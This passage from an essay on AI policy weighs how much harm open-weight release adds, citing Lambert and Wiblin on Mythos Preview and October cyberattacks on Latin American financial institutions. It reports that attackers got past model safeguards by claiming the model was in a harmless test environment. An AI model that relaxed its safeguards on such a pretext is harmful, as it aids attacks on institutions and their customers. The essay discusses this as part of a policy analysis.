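One factual dispute is how much harm released weights add. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, quotes podcast host Rob Wiblin's April warning that Mythos Preview would be "an actual disaster" in criminal hands. Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights, since little had visibly changed a month after GLM-5.3 came out. After the wave of attacks and emergency fixes in October, he largely stood by this but admitted he was nervous.

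In the October events, researchers found the PHP flaws with closed models, and Mother Jones cites a report that hackers attacked 400 financial institutions in Latin America with help from models made by Anthropic, Moonshot and Elon Musk's SpaceXSI. The hackers got past some safeguards by telling the models that they were in a harmless test environment. So closed models can be misused too, and an attacker who loses access to open ones has alternatives. But a company can close an account once it notices an attack, while nobody can shut off a downloaded copy. The October events don't settle how much this difference matters, and better records of which models attackers used would help to show it.

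People also disagree about whether defenders will keep up, and whether limits in one country achieve anything if developers elsewhere release similar models. Evidence could change minds on both questions. If developers elsewhere keep releasing similar models a few months later, an American limit delays the spread of dangerous capabilities by only those months, and the delay is valuable mainly if defenders use it.

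People who agreed on all of this could still reach different conclusions. They might disagree about how to weigh a small chance of irreversible catastrophe against benefits that millions of people would certainly get. They might also disagree about who should decide which defenders to trust with the strongest models. Anthropic made that choice for Mythos Preview, and a government could make it instead. Someone who distrusts both might accept more cyberattacks to avoid needing permission from either.
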